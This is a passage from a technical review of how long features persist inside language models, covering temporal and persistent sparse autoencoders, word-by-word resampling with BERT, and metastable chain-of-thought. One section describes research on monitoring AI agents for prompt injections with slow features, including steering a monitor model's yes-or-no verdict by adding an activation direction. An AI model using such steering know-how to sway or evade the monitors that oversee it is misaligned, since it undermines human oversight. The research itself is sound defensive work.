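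The full model explained 16.0% of the variation in brain activity over the next minute, and removing the slow part reduced this to 11.4%. The relative loss was larger on a second test, which compared two viewings of the same film by the same person. The film is identical both times, so any difference that a model predicts must come from the viewer's own earlier brain activity. The full model explained 5.5% of this difference, and without the slow part it explained 1.2%. Replacing the learned weights with a plain three-minute average lowered the result by 2.8 percentage points on each test, so the longer memory wasn't the only source of the gain. Wei and colleagues built the slow part into the model, so the experiment measures the value of a slow summary but doesn't test whether a network would discover one by itself.

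## Measurements of persistent features inside language models

Researchers who study language models trained on ordinary text usually start from the features inside a model and measure how long they last. To find the features, they use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a few active features from a large dictionary. From the activation x(t) at token t, the SAE computes a list of feature strengths f(t), nearly all of them zero, and then the reconstruction

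x̂(t) = W f(t) + b.

Each column of W is one feature's direction in activation space. Training brings x̂(t) close to x(t) while limiting the number of active features, often to about 20 out of 16,384.

An ordinary SAE computes f(t) from x(t) alone, and its training loss sums the errors at each token, so the order of the tokens doesn't affect the loss. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) shows that this amounts to assuming that the features at each token are independent of those at every other token, and that the number of features needed stays about the same throughout a text. Neither assumption fits language models well. In the paper's measurements, the activations at the previous 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance of the current token's activation, and activations took up more dimensions later in a text.

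A feature can still persist across tokens under these assumptions. A transformer's activation at each token carries information from earlier tokens, so an SAE can detect the same topic separately at each token.

### How long ordinary features last

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the persistence of ordinary SAE features in two small language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Let p(t) be the projection of x(t) onto a feature's direction, and p̄ its average over all tokens. Their measure of persistence at a lag of τ tokens is

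R(τ) = (E[p(t + τ) | active at t] − p̄) / (E[p(t) | active at t] − p̄).

R is 1 if the rise in p that accompanies the feature is still fully present τ tokens later, and 0 if the rise has disappeared. For a Markov chain, R(τ) is exactly λ^τ if p is an eigenfunction and the current state determines whether the feature is active. A "room A" feature in the fly's house would have R(10) = 0.99. R is closer to an eigenvalue than any other measure researchers have applied to SAE features.

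Luo and colleagues compared natural documents with a control made by joining sentences from different documents. The control keeps each sentence intact but has no continuing subject. The median R fell roughly as a power of the lag, with an exponent of about 0.32 in natural documents and 0.9 in the control. By lag 256, it had therefore fallen to about 17% of its lag-1 value in natural documents and to less than 1% in the control.

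A power law has no single relaxation time. The natural curve falls as fast as a mode with a relaxation time of about 31 tokens at a lag of 10 tokens, and about 310 tokens at a lag of 100. The curve would therefore fail the test chemists use, which looks for a relaxation time that levels off. A mixture of many timescales could produce such a curve. So could topics that never change within a document, because a feature that stays raised throughout some documents and is absent from others doesn't decay. The documents were at most 1,024 tokens long and the longest lag was 512, so the data can't rule out unchanging topics.

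The control suggests that much of the persistence comes from the text. The signal soon disappears when each sentence comes from a different source, so in natural documents it must depend on the text staying on one subject. New words about the subject may repeatedly reactivate the feature, or the model may keep representing the subject until the text changes to another. R(τ) would look much the same in either case.

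Disturbing the activations without changing the text can separate these cases. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and Toni J.B., 2026) analyses an interpretability tool from Anthropic that uses the model's response to small disturbances to find directions in its activations. The paper shows that the tool favours directions along which a disturbance grows from layer to layer but stays roughly constant across token positions. Since the text is the same with and without the disturbance, this persistence comes from the model.

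Luo and colleagues also tested whether a feature's earlier activation helps reconstruct later hidden states. Adding activations from one token earlier removed 0.6 to 0.9% of the remaining error in Pythia and about 0.4% in Gemma. Activations from unrelated documents removed none, so the effect is real, but it is small. Between 9% and 24% of features didn't have a positive weight in the fitted correction.

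### Persistence and depth

Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, used the raw activations instead. They centred and scaled them, then averaged the dot products between activations τ tokens apart. They first applied this measure to artificial 32-token sentences, which a program generated by repeatedly replacing each symbol with a pair of symbols, forming a binary tree. A hidden symbol one level above the tokens produces two of them, a symbol two levels up produces four, and so on.

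In the fourth layer of a transformer trained on these sentences, the autocorrelation fell in steps. The steps came at lags of 2, 4 and 8 back from the last input token, exactly where the stretches governed by the relevant hidden symbols end. During training, each step appeared when the network learned the corresponding level of the tree. This is good evidence that a long tail in the autocorrelation can come from an abstract variable. But such a variable holds steady over its stretch of text and then stops mattering, rather than decaying at a constant rate.

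Cagnetta and Acevedo measured how many consecutive tokens each SAE feature stayed active for in natural text, using five language models with up to 9 billion parameters. The median length of these runs and the autocorrelation summed over lags both grew with depth through most of each network. Features that are active more often have longer runs by chance, so they also shuffled the token positions within each text, which preserves how often each feature is active but destroys the order. Shuffling removed most of the growth in run length.

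Part of the autocorrelation came from each text's average activation, which is constant throughout the text. With this average subtracted, the summed autocorrelation stopped rising about halfway through the network. Deeper layers therefore carry more information that is fixed for a whole text, but past the halfway point they don't clearly carry more information that changes slowly within a text.

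They also deleted features from the recorded activations. Deleting one persistent feature lowered the autocorrelation over its run by 3 to 13%, while deleting an active but short-lived feature lowered it by less than 1%. They didn't rerun the model afterward, so the experiment shows which features contribute to the autocorrelation but not whether the model uses them. Since no single feature accounted for much of the autocorrelation, the persistent part of an activation seems to be spread over many features.

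### A contrastive loss on a fifth of the features

If persistence marks the more abstract features, an SAE could use it during training. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025), the Temporal SAE reserves 20% of its features for "high-level" content and leaves the other 80% for local detail. The high-level features are trained to reconstruct the activation as well as they can alone, and the full set is trained to reconstruct it more closely.

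Let zᵢ(t) be the high-level features for the i-th of N pairs of adjacent tokens in a training batch, and let s be the cosine similarity. The extra loss is

−(1/N) Σᵢ log [exp s(zᵢ(t), zᵢ(t − 1)) / Σⱼ exp s(zᵢ(t), zⱼ(t − 1))],

plus the same expression with the roles of the two tokens exchanged. It is low when the high-level features at a token resemble those at the token before and differ from those in the other pairs. The comparison with other pairs prevents a constant output, as the variance constraint does in SFA. The encoder still reads one activation at a time, so it can't produce slow features by smoothing. Of the three methods that add time to an SAE, this one is the closest to SFA.

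Bhalla and colleagues tested the features with probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a label from a few features. They used text from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and labelled each token with its question's subject, the question it belonged to, and its part of speech. Temporal SAEs did clearly better than ordinary ones on subject and question, and as well or only slightly worse on part of speech. The same pattern held for both language models and on two other datasets. The high-level features contained more information about subject and question than the low-level ones, while both groups contained information about part of speech.

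The table gives the change in each probe's score when Bhalla and colleagues altered the method. These probes used five features from Pythia.

| Change to the method | Subject | Which question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise squared change, with no comparison to other pairs | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Compare with a random token up to 24 back | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Make 50% of features high-level | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
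| Make 10% of features high-level | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

The second row shows that a longer lag makes the features much better at identifying the individual question and slightly worse at identifying the subject. The other pairs in a batch mostly come from other documents, so any feature that identifies the document lowers the loss, whether or not it is meaningful. Fixed background noise caused the same problem in predictive networks trained on video.

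When Bhalla and colleagues joined four unrelated texts, some high-level features kept firing after the subject changed. The encoder has no memory, so the language model's own activations must have carried that signal. This is direct evidence that some persistence comes from the model, though it is based on a plot of one spliced text.

They also steered Gemma by raising one feature's activation while the model generated text. With high-level features, the text took on the intended subject over a wide range of steering strengths. With features from an ordinary SAE, strong steering often made the model repeat the same tokens. A high-level feature is normally active throughout a passage, so keeping its activation high that long disturbs the model less.

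The evidence that training reliably separates slow features from fast ones is mixed. The smoothness score is a feature's largest change from one token to the next, relative to the change in the model's activation, averaged over features and texts. Lower scores mean smoother features. On Pythia, Bhalla and colleagues reported 0.09 for the high-level group and 0.17 for the low-level group. Luo and colleagues retrained the method and got the opposite order, with 0.18 and 0.11. Both teams found the high-level group smoother on Gemma, with scores of 0.10 and 0.15.

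### Predictable and novel content

Lubana and colleagues don't reserve any features. Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part that earlier activations can supply and a part that is new:

x̂(t) = D(z_p(t) + z_n(t)).

An attention layer computes the predictable code z_p(t) as a weighted mixture of codes from earlier tokens. An ordinary sparse encoder then computes the novel code z_n(t) from what is left, x(t) − D z_p(t), where D is the feature dictionary. Only the novel code has to be sparse.

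The "predictable" component, z_p(t), is the part of the current activation that a weighted mixture of past activations can reproduce. It isn't a forecast, because the attention layer uses the current activation to compute the weights.

Lubana and colleagues tested whether this part changes slowly by splitting the activations into low and high frequencies with equal energy in each. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the predictable code scored 0.75 with the slow half and 0.18 with the fast half. The novel code scored 0.19 and 0.75 respectively, and ordinary SAEs scored about 0.36 and 0.54. Some of this result follows from the design, because a mixture of many past tokens will usually change slowly whatever the tokens contain.

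Other results are harder to explain in that way. In 50 artificial stories with clear breaks between events, predictable codes were much more alike within an event than across a break. In another test, Gemma read a random walk through a network of words. The links between words were arbitrary, so the model could learn them only from that text. A two-dimensional plot of the predictable codes showed the network's layout clearly, while the other codes showed it only partly. For four of the nine words, replacing the predictable code at the last token with the code for another word changed the model's next prediction as the links implied, and no other code allowed this kind of edit.

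The method worked best in the middle layers of a network. In a deeper layer of a Llama model, the novel code became dominant during training and the predictable code contributed little. Lubana and colleagues suggest that late layers discard context that is no longer needed to predict the next token.

### One coefficient per feature

Both methods divide the features or codes into two groups in advance. The Persistent SAE of Luo and colleagues instead learns a separate timescale for each feature. At every token, a sparse encoder produces an activation a(t) for the feature, and the feature's state h(t) is a running average of these activations:

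h(t) = κ h(t − 1) + (1 − κ) a(t), x̂(t) = W h(t) + b.

The coefficient κ equals 0.999/(1 + e^(−l)), where training adjusts l for each feature, so κ lies between 0 and 0.999. (Luo and colleagues write it as λ, but it isn't an eigenvalue of the language model.) The state starts at zero in each 256-token training sequence. The limit of about 20 active features per token applies to a(t), while h(t) can have hundreds of small nonzero entries left over from earlier tokens.

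The SAEs had 16,384 features and were trained on about 500 million tokens. They reconstructed the activations about as well as ordinary SAEs, explaining 93% of the variance in Pythia and 73% in Gemma. When the decoder used only the 20 largest entries of the state, they explained 92% and 69%, so the remaining entries contribute little to the reconstruction.

Most coefficients were small, with a median of about 0.13 and a 95th percentile of about 0.44 in Pythia. Without new activations, a state with κ = 0.13 falls by a factor of e in half a token, and one with κ = 0.44 in 1.2 tokens. Five slow features that Luo and colleagues describe from Gemma have coefficients between 0.77 and 0.92, which correspond to decay times of 4 to 12 tokens. Five different starting values gave nearly the same distribution of coefficients. Larger language models tended to have larger coefficients, and the median rose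 from 0.125 in Pythia-160M to 0.338 in Pythia-12B.

Luo and colleagues call a feature slow if its coefficient is in the top 1% and fast if it is in the bottom 50%. The table compares the two groups.

| | Pythia, slow | Pythia, fast | Gemma, slow | Gemma, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness of the state h(t), lower is smoother | 0.047 | 0.195 | 0.034 | 0.175 |
| Smoothness of the activation a(t) | 0.206 | 0.215 | 0.263 | 0.202 |
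| Automated interpretability of a(t), higher is better | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

The states of slow features are very smooth, but the averaging formula guarantees much of that smoothness. With κ = 0.9, a sudden jump in a(t) moves h(t) by only a tenth as much. The activations being averaged aren't smooth. In Gemma, slow features have rougher activations than fast ones, and in both models their activations are rougher than those of ordinary SAE features, which score about 0.15. Slow features are also more likely than fast ones to fire at punctuation and conjunctions. A typical slow feature therefore fires in bursts, and the running average joins them together, a kind of smoothing that SFA rules out.

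### What the coefficient measures

An eigenvalue is a property of the process itself, whereas κ describes how much of its old state the autoencoder should keep to reconstruct the next activation. The two can differ greatly, partly because the autoencoder's design limits new activations but not the state it carries over.

Suppose a document's subject contributes one unit along some direction at every token. The subject never changes, so its eigenvalue is 1. A feature with κ = 0 could represent it perfectly by firing at every token. With κ = 0.9, the feature could fire with strength 5 at every fifth token, and its state would stay between about 0.8 and 1.2. This is slightly less accurate but uses a fifth as many activations, which leaves more for other features. The best κ therefore depends on the competition for activations as well as on how long the subject lasts. This would also explain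 why slow features fire in bursts.

We can still use the coefficient κ to rank features by persistence, but we can't convert it into a relaxation time for the language model. When Luo and colleagues sorted the features into five groups by κ, the groups with larger κ also had larger R(τ) at every lag. This is a fair check because R(τ) comes from the language model's activations and doesn't involve the running average. The high-level and low-level groups of the Temporal SAE showed no clear difference in R(τ).

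The cap and the training window also limit the coefficient. At the cap of 0.999, a state lasts about 1,000 tokens, but training on 256-token windows can't reinforce memory beyond 256 tokens. Neither limit seems to matter for most features. Lengthening the window from 32 to 512 tokens raised the median coefficient from 0.122 to 0.151 and the 95th percentile by about 0.11. The limits could still affect the few slowest features, which are of most interest for abstraction.

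One number per feature also leaves out any influence of one feature on another. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, fit a model with such influences. For a lag of one token, it is

z(t) = B z(t − 1) + M z(t) + ε(t),

where z(t) is the list of features, B contains the effects of earlier features, M contains the effects of features on one another at the same token, and ε(t) is independent noise. Solving for z(t) gives the one-step matrix (1 − M)⁻¹B. This is much closer to a transition matrix, and its eigenvalues would be those of the fitted process. They would match the language model's own dynamics only if the linear model were accurate, and the proof that the features are recoverable requires sparse connections between them.

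### Why slow features are harder to explain

The interpretability score in the table comes from an automated test. A language model is given the passages where a feature is most active and writes a short description. It then uses the description to predict whether the feature's activation will pass a threshold in new passages. Slow features scored about 0.1 lower than fast ones in both models.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the test and the features. Fast features often respond to a particular string, such as "U.S. Pat. No.", so a description can specify exactly where they fire. Slow features tend to follow a broad subject, such as cosmology, and their activity is spread over a passage. The judge can't predict from the subject alone which comma will activate the feature. Several slow features may also receive nearly the same description.

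This explanation is plausible but untested, because the scores cover only the activation a(t), not the persistent state h(t). One test would be to have the judge predict the average state over a whole passage, for both slow and fast features. If the explanation is right, slow features should then score as well as fast ones. If they don't, they may be less coherent. To check for overlapping descriptions, researchers could give the judge the descriptions of two slow features and have it decide which one has the higher state in a given passage.

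### Tracking the subject of a text

Luo and colleagues tested slow features as a group by joining segments on different MMLU subjects and training a probe to predict the current subject at each token. The table gives the results for Gemma as areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second and third rows are for an ordinary SAE to which a running average was added after training and whose decoder was then refit.

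| Features and order of selection | Variance explained | 1% of features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, random order | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary SAE averaged with κ = 0.9, random order | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary SAE averaged with learned κ, slowest first | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Persistent SAE, random order | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Persistent SAE, slowest first | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

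The slowest 1% of the Persistent SAE's features, 164 in all, gave nearly as good a result as the full dictionary. Choosing features by slowness also did nearly as well as choosing them with the subject labels. The labelled method scored each feature by how much its average state differed between one subject and the rest, so it is a sensible benchmark but not the best possible selection. The slowest features, chosen without labels, contained most of the information about the subject, which is the most encouraging result from these studies for the general proposal.

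In the second row, a plain running average of every ordinary feature, with a memory of about nine tokens, reached 0.91 when the probe could use all the features, which is higher than any version of the Persistent SAE. Averaging alone therefore reveals the subject. The Persistent SAE's advantage is that it concentrates this information in a few features and still reconstructs the activations. The third row shows that this advantage depends on learning the features and their timescales together, because coefficients fitted afterwards didn't pick out the right features.

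A comparison within a single spliced text also supports this reading. On a scale from −1 to 1, the similarity between slow-feature states was 0.57 higher for tokens on the same subject than for tokens on different subjects. For the same features' activations before averaging, the difference was 0.03. A running average of the input words would be a useful additional control, since a few technical terms may be enough to identify the subject.

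Features on the same subject also tend to fire near one another. For each feature, Luo and colleagues found the eight other features that most often fired within 16 tokens of it. They then followed a text with a new document on either the same subject or a different one. These eight features were more active when the subject continued, and the difference lasted for up to 256 tokens. The original feature showed a smaller difference, and randomly chosen features of similar frequency and coefficient showed none. Information about the subject is therefore partly redundant across features, much as a group of about 30 contacts all reflected the opening of the lysozyme mouth.

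### Monitoring for prompt injection

A prompt injection is an instruction an attacker hides in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The agent may act on it hundreds of tokens later, so a monitor has to keep track of it. Luo and colleagues tested slow features for this purpose on records from AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel and office work. The agents ran on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The researchers used only attacks that failed, so that the monitor couldn't detect them just by looking for a harmful action.

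Gemma-2-2B read each record as the monitor. The researchers trained a probe at the last token of the untrusted text to detect an injection, then applied the same probe up to 350 tokens later. Fast features and ordinary SAEs were the most accurate at first, but their accuracy fell towards chance. Slow features started lower but kept more of the signal. Since the researchers didn't retrain the probe at each distance, the comparison favours features that represent the injection the same way throughout. The other representations might still contain the information in a changed form.

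The running average can't explain much of the retention unless the relevant coefficients are very close to 1. With κ = 0.92, the highest value among the published examples, less than 2% of a state is left after 50 tokens. Luo and colleagues suggest that the same features also keep firing as the monitor processes later text. This may happen because the monitor retains information about the injection, or because the later text refers to it, for example when the agent comments on a suspicious instruction. Setting the states to zero at the end of the untrusted text would show how much the average contributes, and replacing the later text with neutral text would test whether the monitor itself retains the information.

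The researchers then checked whether the signal affects the monitor's answer. They cut off the record at each distance and asked Gemma whether it should be flagged for prompt injection. They took the 128 features with the largest probe weights and combined their directions into one. They scaled this direction to 10% of the size of the activation at the question's last token, then either added it to that activation or subtracted it. They measured how strongly Gemma favoured "yes" over "no" in each case and took half the difference as the effect.

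The direction from slow features had the largest and most consistently positive effect at every distance, while directions from ordinary SAEs had small or negative effects. This is causal evidence that the slow-feature direction can push the monitor towards "yes", but a direction that encouraged "yes" to any question would do the same. Asking the monitor unrelated yes-or-no questions would test whether this direction does that. Gemma read the records after a different model had produced them, so changing Gemma's activations could alter its verdict but not the agent's behaviour.

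## How slowly text generated by language models mixes

Sampling from a language model is a random process, so we can ask what stays the same while a model keeps rewriting a text. Wentworth based a second definition of abstraction on nearly the same question. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* starts with a list of variables that describe a system, such as the motions of the atoms in many small patches of a spinning gear. We repeatedly pick a variable at random and replace its value with one drawn from its distribution given all the others. Redundant information is whatever we still know about the original values after many redraws, and Wentworth identifies abstractions with information of this kind. Redrawing a patch of the gear erases the rattling of its atoms but preserves the gear's speed, because the new motions depend on those of the other patches, which still carry information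 about the speed.

A step here is a redraw, not an interval of physical time. A long relaxation time therefore means that many parts of the system carry some of the same information, even if the gear stops a second later. The definition covers redundancy across space, and also across time if the variables include snapshots from different moments.

Two of Wentworth's examples show where slow modes come from. The first is a coin and a written record of how it landed. If the record is always right, redrawing either one given the other leaves it unchanged, so the result lasts forever. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, redrawing the two in turn multiplies the expected value of the result (+1 for heads, −1 for tails) by 0.8 at each redraw, which gives a relaxation time of about 4.5 redraws. In the second, somebody measures a stick N times with independent errors. Each round redraws the length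 given the measurements, then the measurements given the length. If the variance of stick lengths equals the variance of the measurement errors, the eigenvalue per round is N/(N + 1), so the relaxation time is about N rounds and directly measures how redundant the length is.

Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling, and physicists call it Glauber dynamics. They normally use it to sample from complicated distributions, where slow mixing is a nuisance. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner noted informally that redundant information corresponds to long mixing times. Wentworth's theorems instead let the number of variables go to infinity. The main theorem is that distant parts of a system are independent given everything that redrawing conserves. It relies on an earlier theorem, and Wentworth later told Chan, Lang and Jenner that his proof of the earlier theorem was wrong.

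Redrawing one variable at a time also has a flaw. If a system consists of pairs of identical variables, a redrawn variable always takes the value of its twin, so even trivial details never change. Chan, Lang and Jenner recommend redrawing several variables at once in *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions*, an appendix to their critique.

The appendix also proposes an experiment on images of handwritten digits. A model trained to generate such images would produce one, then redraw it pixel by pixel, predicting each pixel from all the others. Optimistically, a six would remain a six, perhaps in the same handwriting, while the pixels change. The three offered this as a starting point for discussion, and warned that a trained model may assign high probability to images that don't look like digits at all.

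### Redrawing text one word at a time

A masked language model needs almost no adaptation for the same experiment on text, because it is trained to predict a hidden word from the words on both sides. *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (Sana, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. Each step hides one randomly chosen token and draws a replacement from BERT's predictions. The probability of each candidate is proportional to exp(score/T), where T is the temperature. T = 1 gives the model's own probabilities, and a lower T makes its top choice more likely. Every token always has some chance of being drawn, so the chain has a single stationary distribution and converges to it from any starting text.

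However, the model's predictions don't quite match any single joint distribution over sentences. If they did, we could replace two words in a sentence in either order and the log-probability ratios would add up to the same total. Sana and colleagues compared the two orders for 300 random pairs of replacements per model. The totals differed by 0.64 on average for the smaller BERT and by 0.71 to 0.80 for four other masked models. The difference is exactly zero for GPT-2, which generates text from left to right and does define a joint distribution.

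The chain is more likely to go round the four versions of the sentence in one direction than in the other, and the difference between the two totals is the log of the ratio of these probabilities. Here the difference is 0.64, so one direction is 1.9 times as likely as the other. The chain is therefore irreversible, so its eigenvalues can be complex and the variational bounds for reversible processes don't apply. Redrawing words according to GPT-2's joint distribution would avoid this, but each redraw would require scoring the sentence with every word in the vocabulary.

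### A fast regime and a slow one

Sana and colleagues prove a theorem about each regime. For the fast one, let α be the greatest total influence that the other positions can have on the prediction at one position. The influence of a position is the largest change, in total variation distance, that altering the word there can cause. If α is below 1, then after at most

n ln(4n)/(1 − α)

steps, a text of n tokens has mixed, in the sense that the probability of any event is within ¼ of its stationary value. The proof runs two copies of the chain side by side, always redraws the same position in both, and makes the new words agree as often as possible. Each redraw can remove an old difference or create a new one, and if influence is weak enough, removal wins. (The published proof sums the influence of one position on the others instead of the reverse, but a standard argument about the position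 most likely to differ gives the same bound.)

The slow theorem concerns a basin, a set of texts that the chain might have trouble leaving. Suppose that at every position where changing one word could take the text out of the basin, the current word is the model's first choice and scores at least g higher than any word that would take the text out. Then the chance of leaving the basin in one step is at most Ve^(−g/T), where V is the vocabulary size. If the basin also has no more than half the stationary probability, the mixing time is at least e^(g/T)/(4V). The argument is the same kind as for the earlier bounds on metastable sets, but it uses score margins instead of eigenvalues.

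Neither theorem is very informative about BERT at ordinary temperatures. On a 14-token sentence, α was at least 1.04 at T = 10 and at least 0.94 at T = 11, so the fast theorem requires a temperature above 10, where the output is incoherent. The slow theorem instead requires a lower temperature to be useful. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, so at T = 1 the margin must exceed about 11.7 for the bound to reach one step. Of the observed traps, the one with the highest minimum margin had a minimum of 7.46, which gives a bound of 0.014 steps, but it lasted 4,950 steps.

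The experiments are more informative, although they use two measures that can disagree. The first is how long a text takes to become unrelated to the original, as judged using a separate embedding model. With BERT at temperature 1.4, this time grew in proportion to n ln n for a text of n tokens, as does the time needed to redraw every token at least once. The second is how long two runs started from different passages take to become identical. With RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, the runs usually failed to do so within 10,000 steps at temperatures below about 1.5 to 2, and longer texts needed higher temperatures. The first measure can miss slow mixing, because a text can lose its original meaning and then get stuck somewhere else. Two runs may also lose all trace of their starting passages without ever becoming identical, so the second measure can exaggerate slow mixing.

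The n ln n result is also evidence about how redundantly a passage's words carry its meaning. If they carried it the way many measurements of a stick carry its length, the meaning would survive about n rounds, or n² individual redraws. At T = 1.4 it is lost much sooner.

Lower temperatures slow mixing. At T = 0.1, a passage about rabies stayed close to its original meaning for thousands of steps, and at T = 0.01 it hardly changed in 10,000. As T approaches zero, any sentence in which every token is clearly the model's top choice becomes nearly permanent, whatever its topic. A relaxation time from such a chain therefore means little without the temperature, and only T = 1 reflects the probabilities the model learned.

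### Do traps preserve meaning?

To find traps, Sana and colleagues ran 30 chains of 10,000 steps at T = 1 and flagged stretches in which the embedding moved very little over 300 steps. They found 17 traps, averaging 671 steps each and making up about 4% of all steps. One trap accounts for more than 40% of the trapped steps. The table lists some of the traps. A word's margin is its score minus the score of the highest-scoring alternative.

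| Text in the trap | Steps | Average margin | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A row of 15 full stops | 4,950 | 9.14 | 7.46 |
| Theme song for *Jesus Christ Superstar* | 650 | 5.44 | 0.56 |
| "It took me a moment to figure out" | 350 | 5.78 | 0.01 |
| Winners get two points, losers one | 1,200 | 4.12 | −1.06 |
| Population density per square mile | 300 | 9.23 | −0.22 |
| Numbered list of odd phrases | 650 | 3.10 | −9.56 |

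Four of the 17 traps met the margin condition of the slow theorem, and every word in them was the one BERT rated most probable in its position. In each of the other 13, BERT rated at least one word less probable than an alternative, yet some of these traps lasted longer than three of the four that met the condition. Sana and colleagues attribute this to collective stability, in which the surrounding words hold the structure in place.

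The margins suggest that many traps are families of similar sentences. In the *Superstar* sentence, the weakest word is only 1.75 times as likely as its best rival, so redrawing it changes it more than a third of the time. In a text of 20 tokens, the word should change about a dozen times in 650 steps. The sentence presumably kept changing slightly and reverting while the embedding stayed in the same region. One chain also spent over 3,000 steps on variations of a sentence about population density, with different numbers. Such a template, which survives while its details change, is a small-scale version of what Wentworth's definition requires.

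Other traps are just repeated text. The longest-lasting one has no meaning, and the tight clusters in Sana and colleagues' plots of the chains correspond to identical sentences. They also examined 200 samples of 100-token texts with exactly 90 exclamation marks, and in every sample the next redraw was more likely to add an exclamation mark than to remove one. They conclude that the time to escape grows exponentially with text length, but that requires the same tendency over a range of counts, and they tested only one.

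In an earlier experiment, Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022, *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*) found even longer repetition. BERT produced exactly the same sentence for up to 5,000 epochs, where an epoch is roughly one redraw per token. They attribute this to words that keep one another from changing. Once a chain reaches "Papua New Guinea", for example, it is unlikely to change any of the three words while the other two remain. They wanted representative samples, so they added a 0.1% chance per epoch of restarting from a blank sentence. This removed the long repetitions, but it also limits every relaxation time to about 1,000 epochs, so the corrected chain can't be used to look for slower modes.

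Redrawing several words at once would help distinguish locked phrases from lasting subjects. *Promises and Pitfalls of Generative Masked Language Modeling* (2024) proves, for a simplified model with one tightly coupled group of variables, that a sampler can quickly escape a locked state if it redraws at least as many variables at once as the group contains. In a 20-token text, a step that redraws a random half of the tokens would include all three words of "Papua New Guinea" about one time in ten. If the text still stayed on the subject of Pacific islands, the subject would be redundant in a more interesting sense than the name. A masked model predicts several blanks independently, so the sampler would have to fill them one at a time.

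Text that traps the chain isn't necessarily true either. In one run, a sentence about ornamental guacamole served with boiled cigars lasted from step 2,000 until the run ended at step 10,000. Each word fits its neighbours, which is the chain's only criterion.

### The subject of a rewritten text

The subject of a document is the kind of abstraction that should last longer than individual words. Sana and colleagues started 50 BERT chains on five subjects. A separate classifier scored each text against nine subject labels, so a uniform guess would give each label a score of 0.11.

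| Original subject | Its score at the start | Its score after 10,000 steps | Politics score after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Sport | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Food | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Technology | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

The original subject had mostly disappeared by the end. With 20 tokens, the usual length in these experiments, 10,000 steps redraw each token about 500 times, so this result doesn't show whether the subject lasted longer than the original words. Testing that would require comparing how fast the subject score decays with how fast the individual words do. The classifier scored the texts every 200 steps, so the records could be used for at least part of this comparison.

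Sana and colleagues emphasise politics as a region that the chains keep visiting. The politics score rose for every starting subject, and it exceeded 0.11 at least once in 46 of the 50 chains. But each chain had about 50 chances to exceed that level, and without the same count for the other labels, we can't tell whether politics is unusual in this respect. The high average for food comes from two chains.

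Chains also settled in different places depending on the model. RoBERTa's chains tended towards news and multilingual political fragments, while those of ModernBERT, a newer model, more often ended up in instructions or computer code. The comparison used only five chains per subject for these two models, but it is evidence against treating the slow regions of a model's output as natural abstractions, which different learners should share.

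Fixing the first few words changes what BERT writes about. It wrote about general relativity after "Albert Einstein said that" and about playing time after "LeBron James said that". "The little kid said that" led to text about terrorists planning an attack, probably because the phrase resembles the attributions in news reports. These are single examples, and they show association more than persistence, because the chain never redraws the prefix. The prefix therefore keeps affecting the subject however quickly the rest of the text mixes.

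Larger models show similar behaviour when they repeatedly process their own output. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) followed this process for 50 rounds. When the model always chose its most likely token, it usually settled within a few rounds into a fixed sentence or a short cycle of near-paraphrases, and the cycles differed between models. Random sampling delayed the repetition. The outcome also depends on the instruction. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) reports that repeated paraphrasing may draw texts together in meaning, while repeated negation may spread them apart. It also reports that an apparently stable cluster may be an artefact of the sampling or the prompt.

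### Reasoning as movement between clusters

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2025) models this as a Markov chain whose states are whole assertions, such as equations. In this model, easy steps, such as rearranging an equation, stay within a cluster of states, while hard steps, such as applying the right theorem, move to another cluster. Hard steps are rare, so the chain tends to stay in one cluster for a long time and mixes slowly.

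Suppose there are K clusters of about M states each, and a hard step has probability about ε where one is available. The model spends roughly 1/M of its time at a state with an exit and takes the exit with probability ε, so it needs about M/ε steps to leave a cluster. If a typical problem requires a number of hard steps proportional to K, the expected time to reach the answer is about KM/ε, up to constants and logarithmic factors. Kim and colleagues prove this for small enough ε.

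Search can provably find the hard steps. The procedure starts several random walks from the same state, lets them explore the cluster, and records the first move each makes out of it. Repeating this from enough starting points finds all the hard steps with high probability, in about the time needed to solve one problem without search. Raising the probability of those steps tenfold makes later problems about ten times faster to solve, up to a limit. Reinforcement learning can build the same change into the model with little change to its other behaviour.

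A smaller model can also learn only the moves between clusters. It has K states instead of about KM, and it finds a route in time proportional to K, whatever the value of ε. A planner can use this metastable abstraction to find the sequence of ideas first and fill in the algebra later. The smaller model nearly preserves the probability of reaching another cluster before returning to the current one. If all the hard steps into a cluster arrive at the same state, the model also moves directly from one cluster to another only when a hard step leads from the first to the second.

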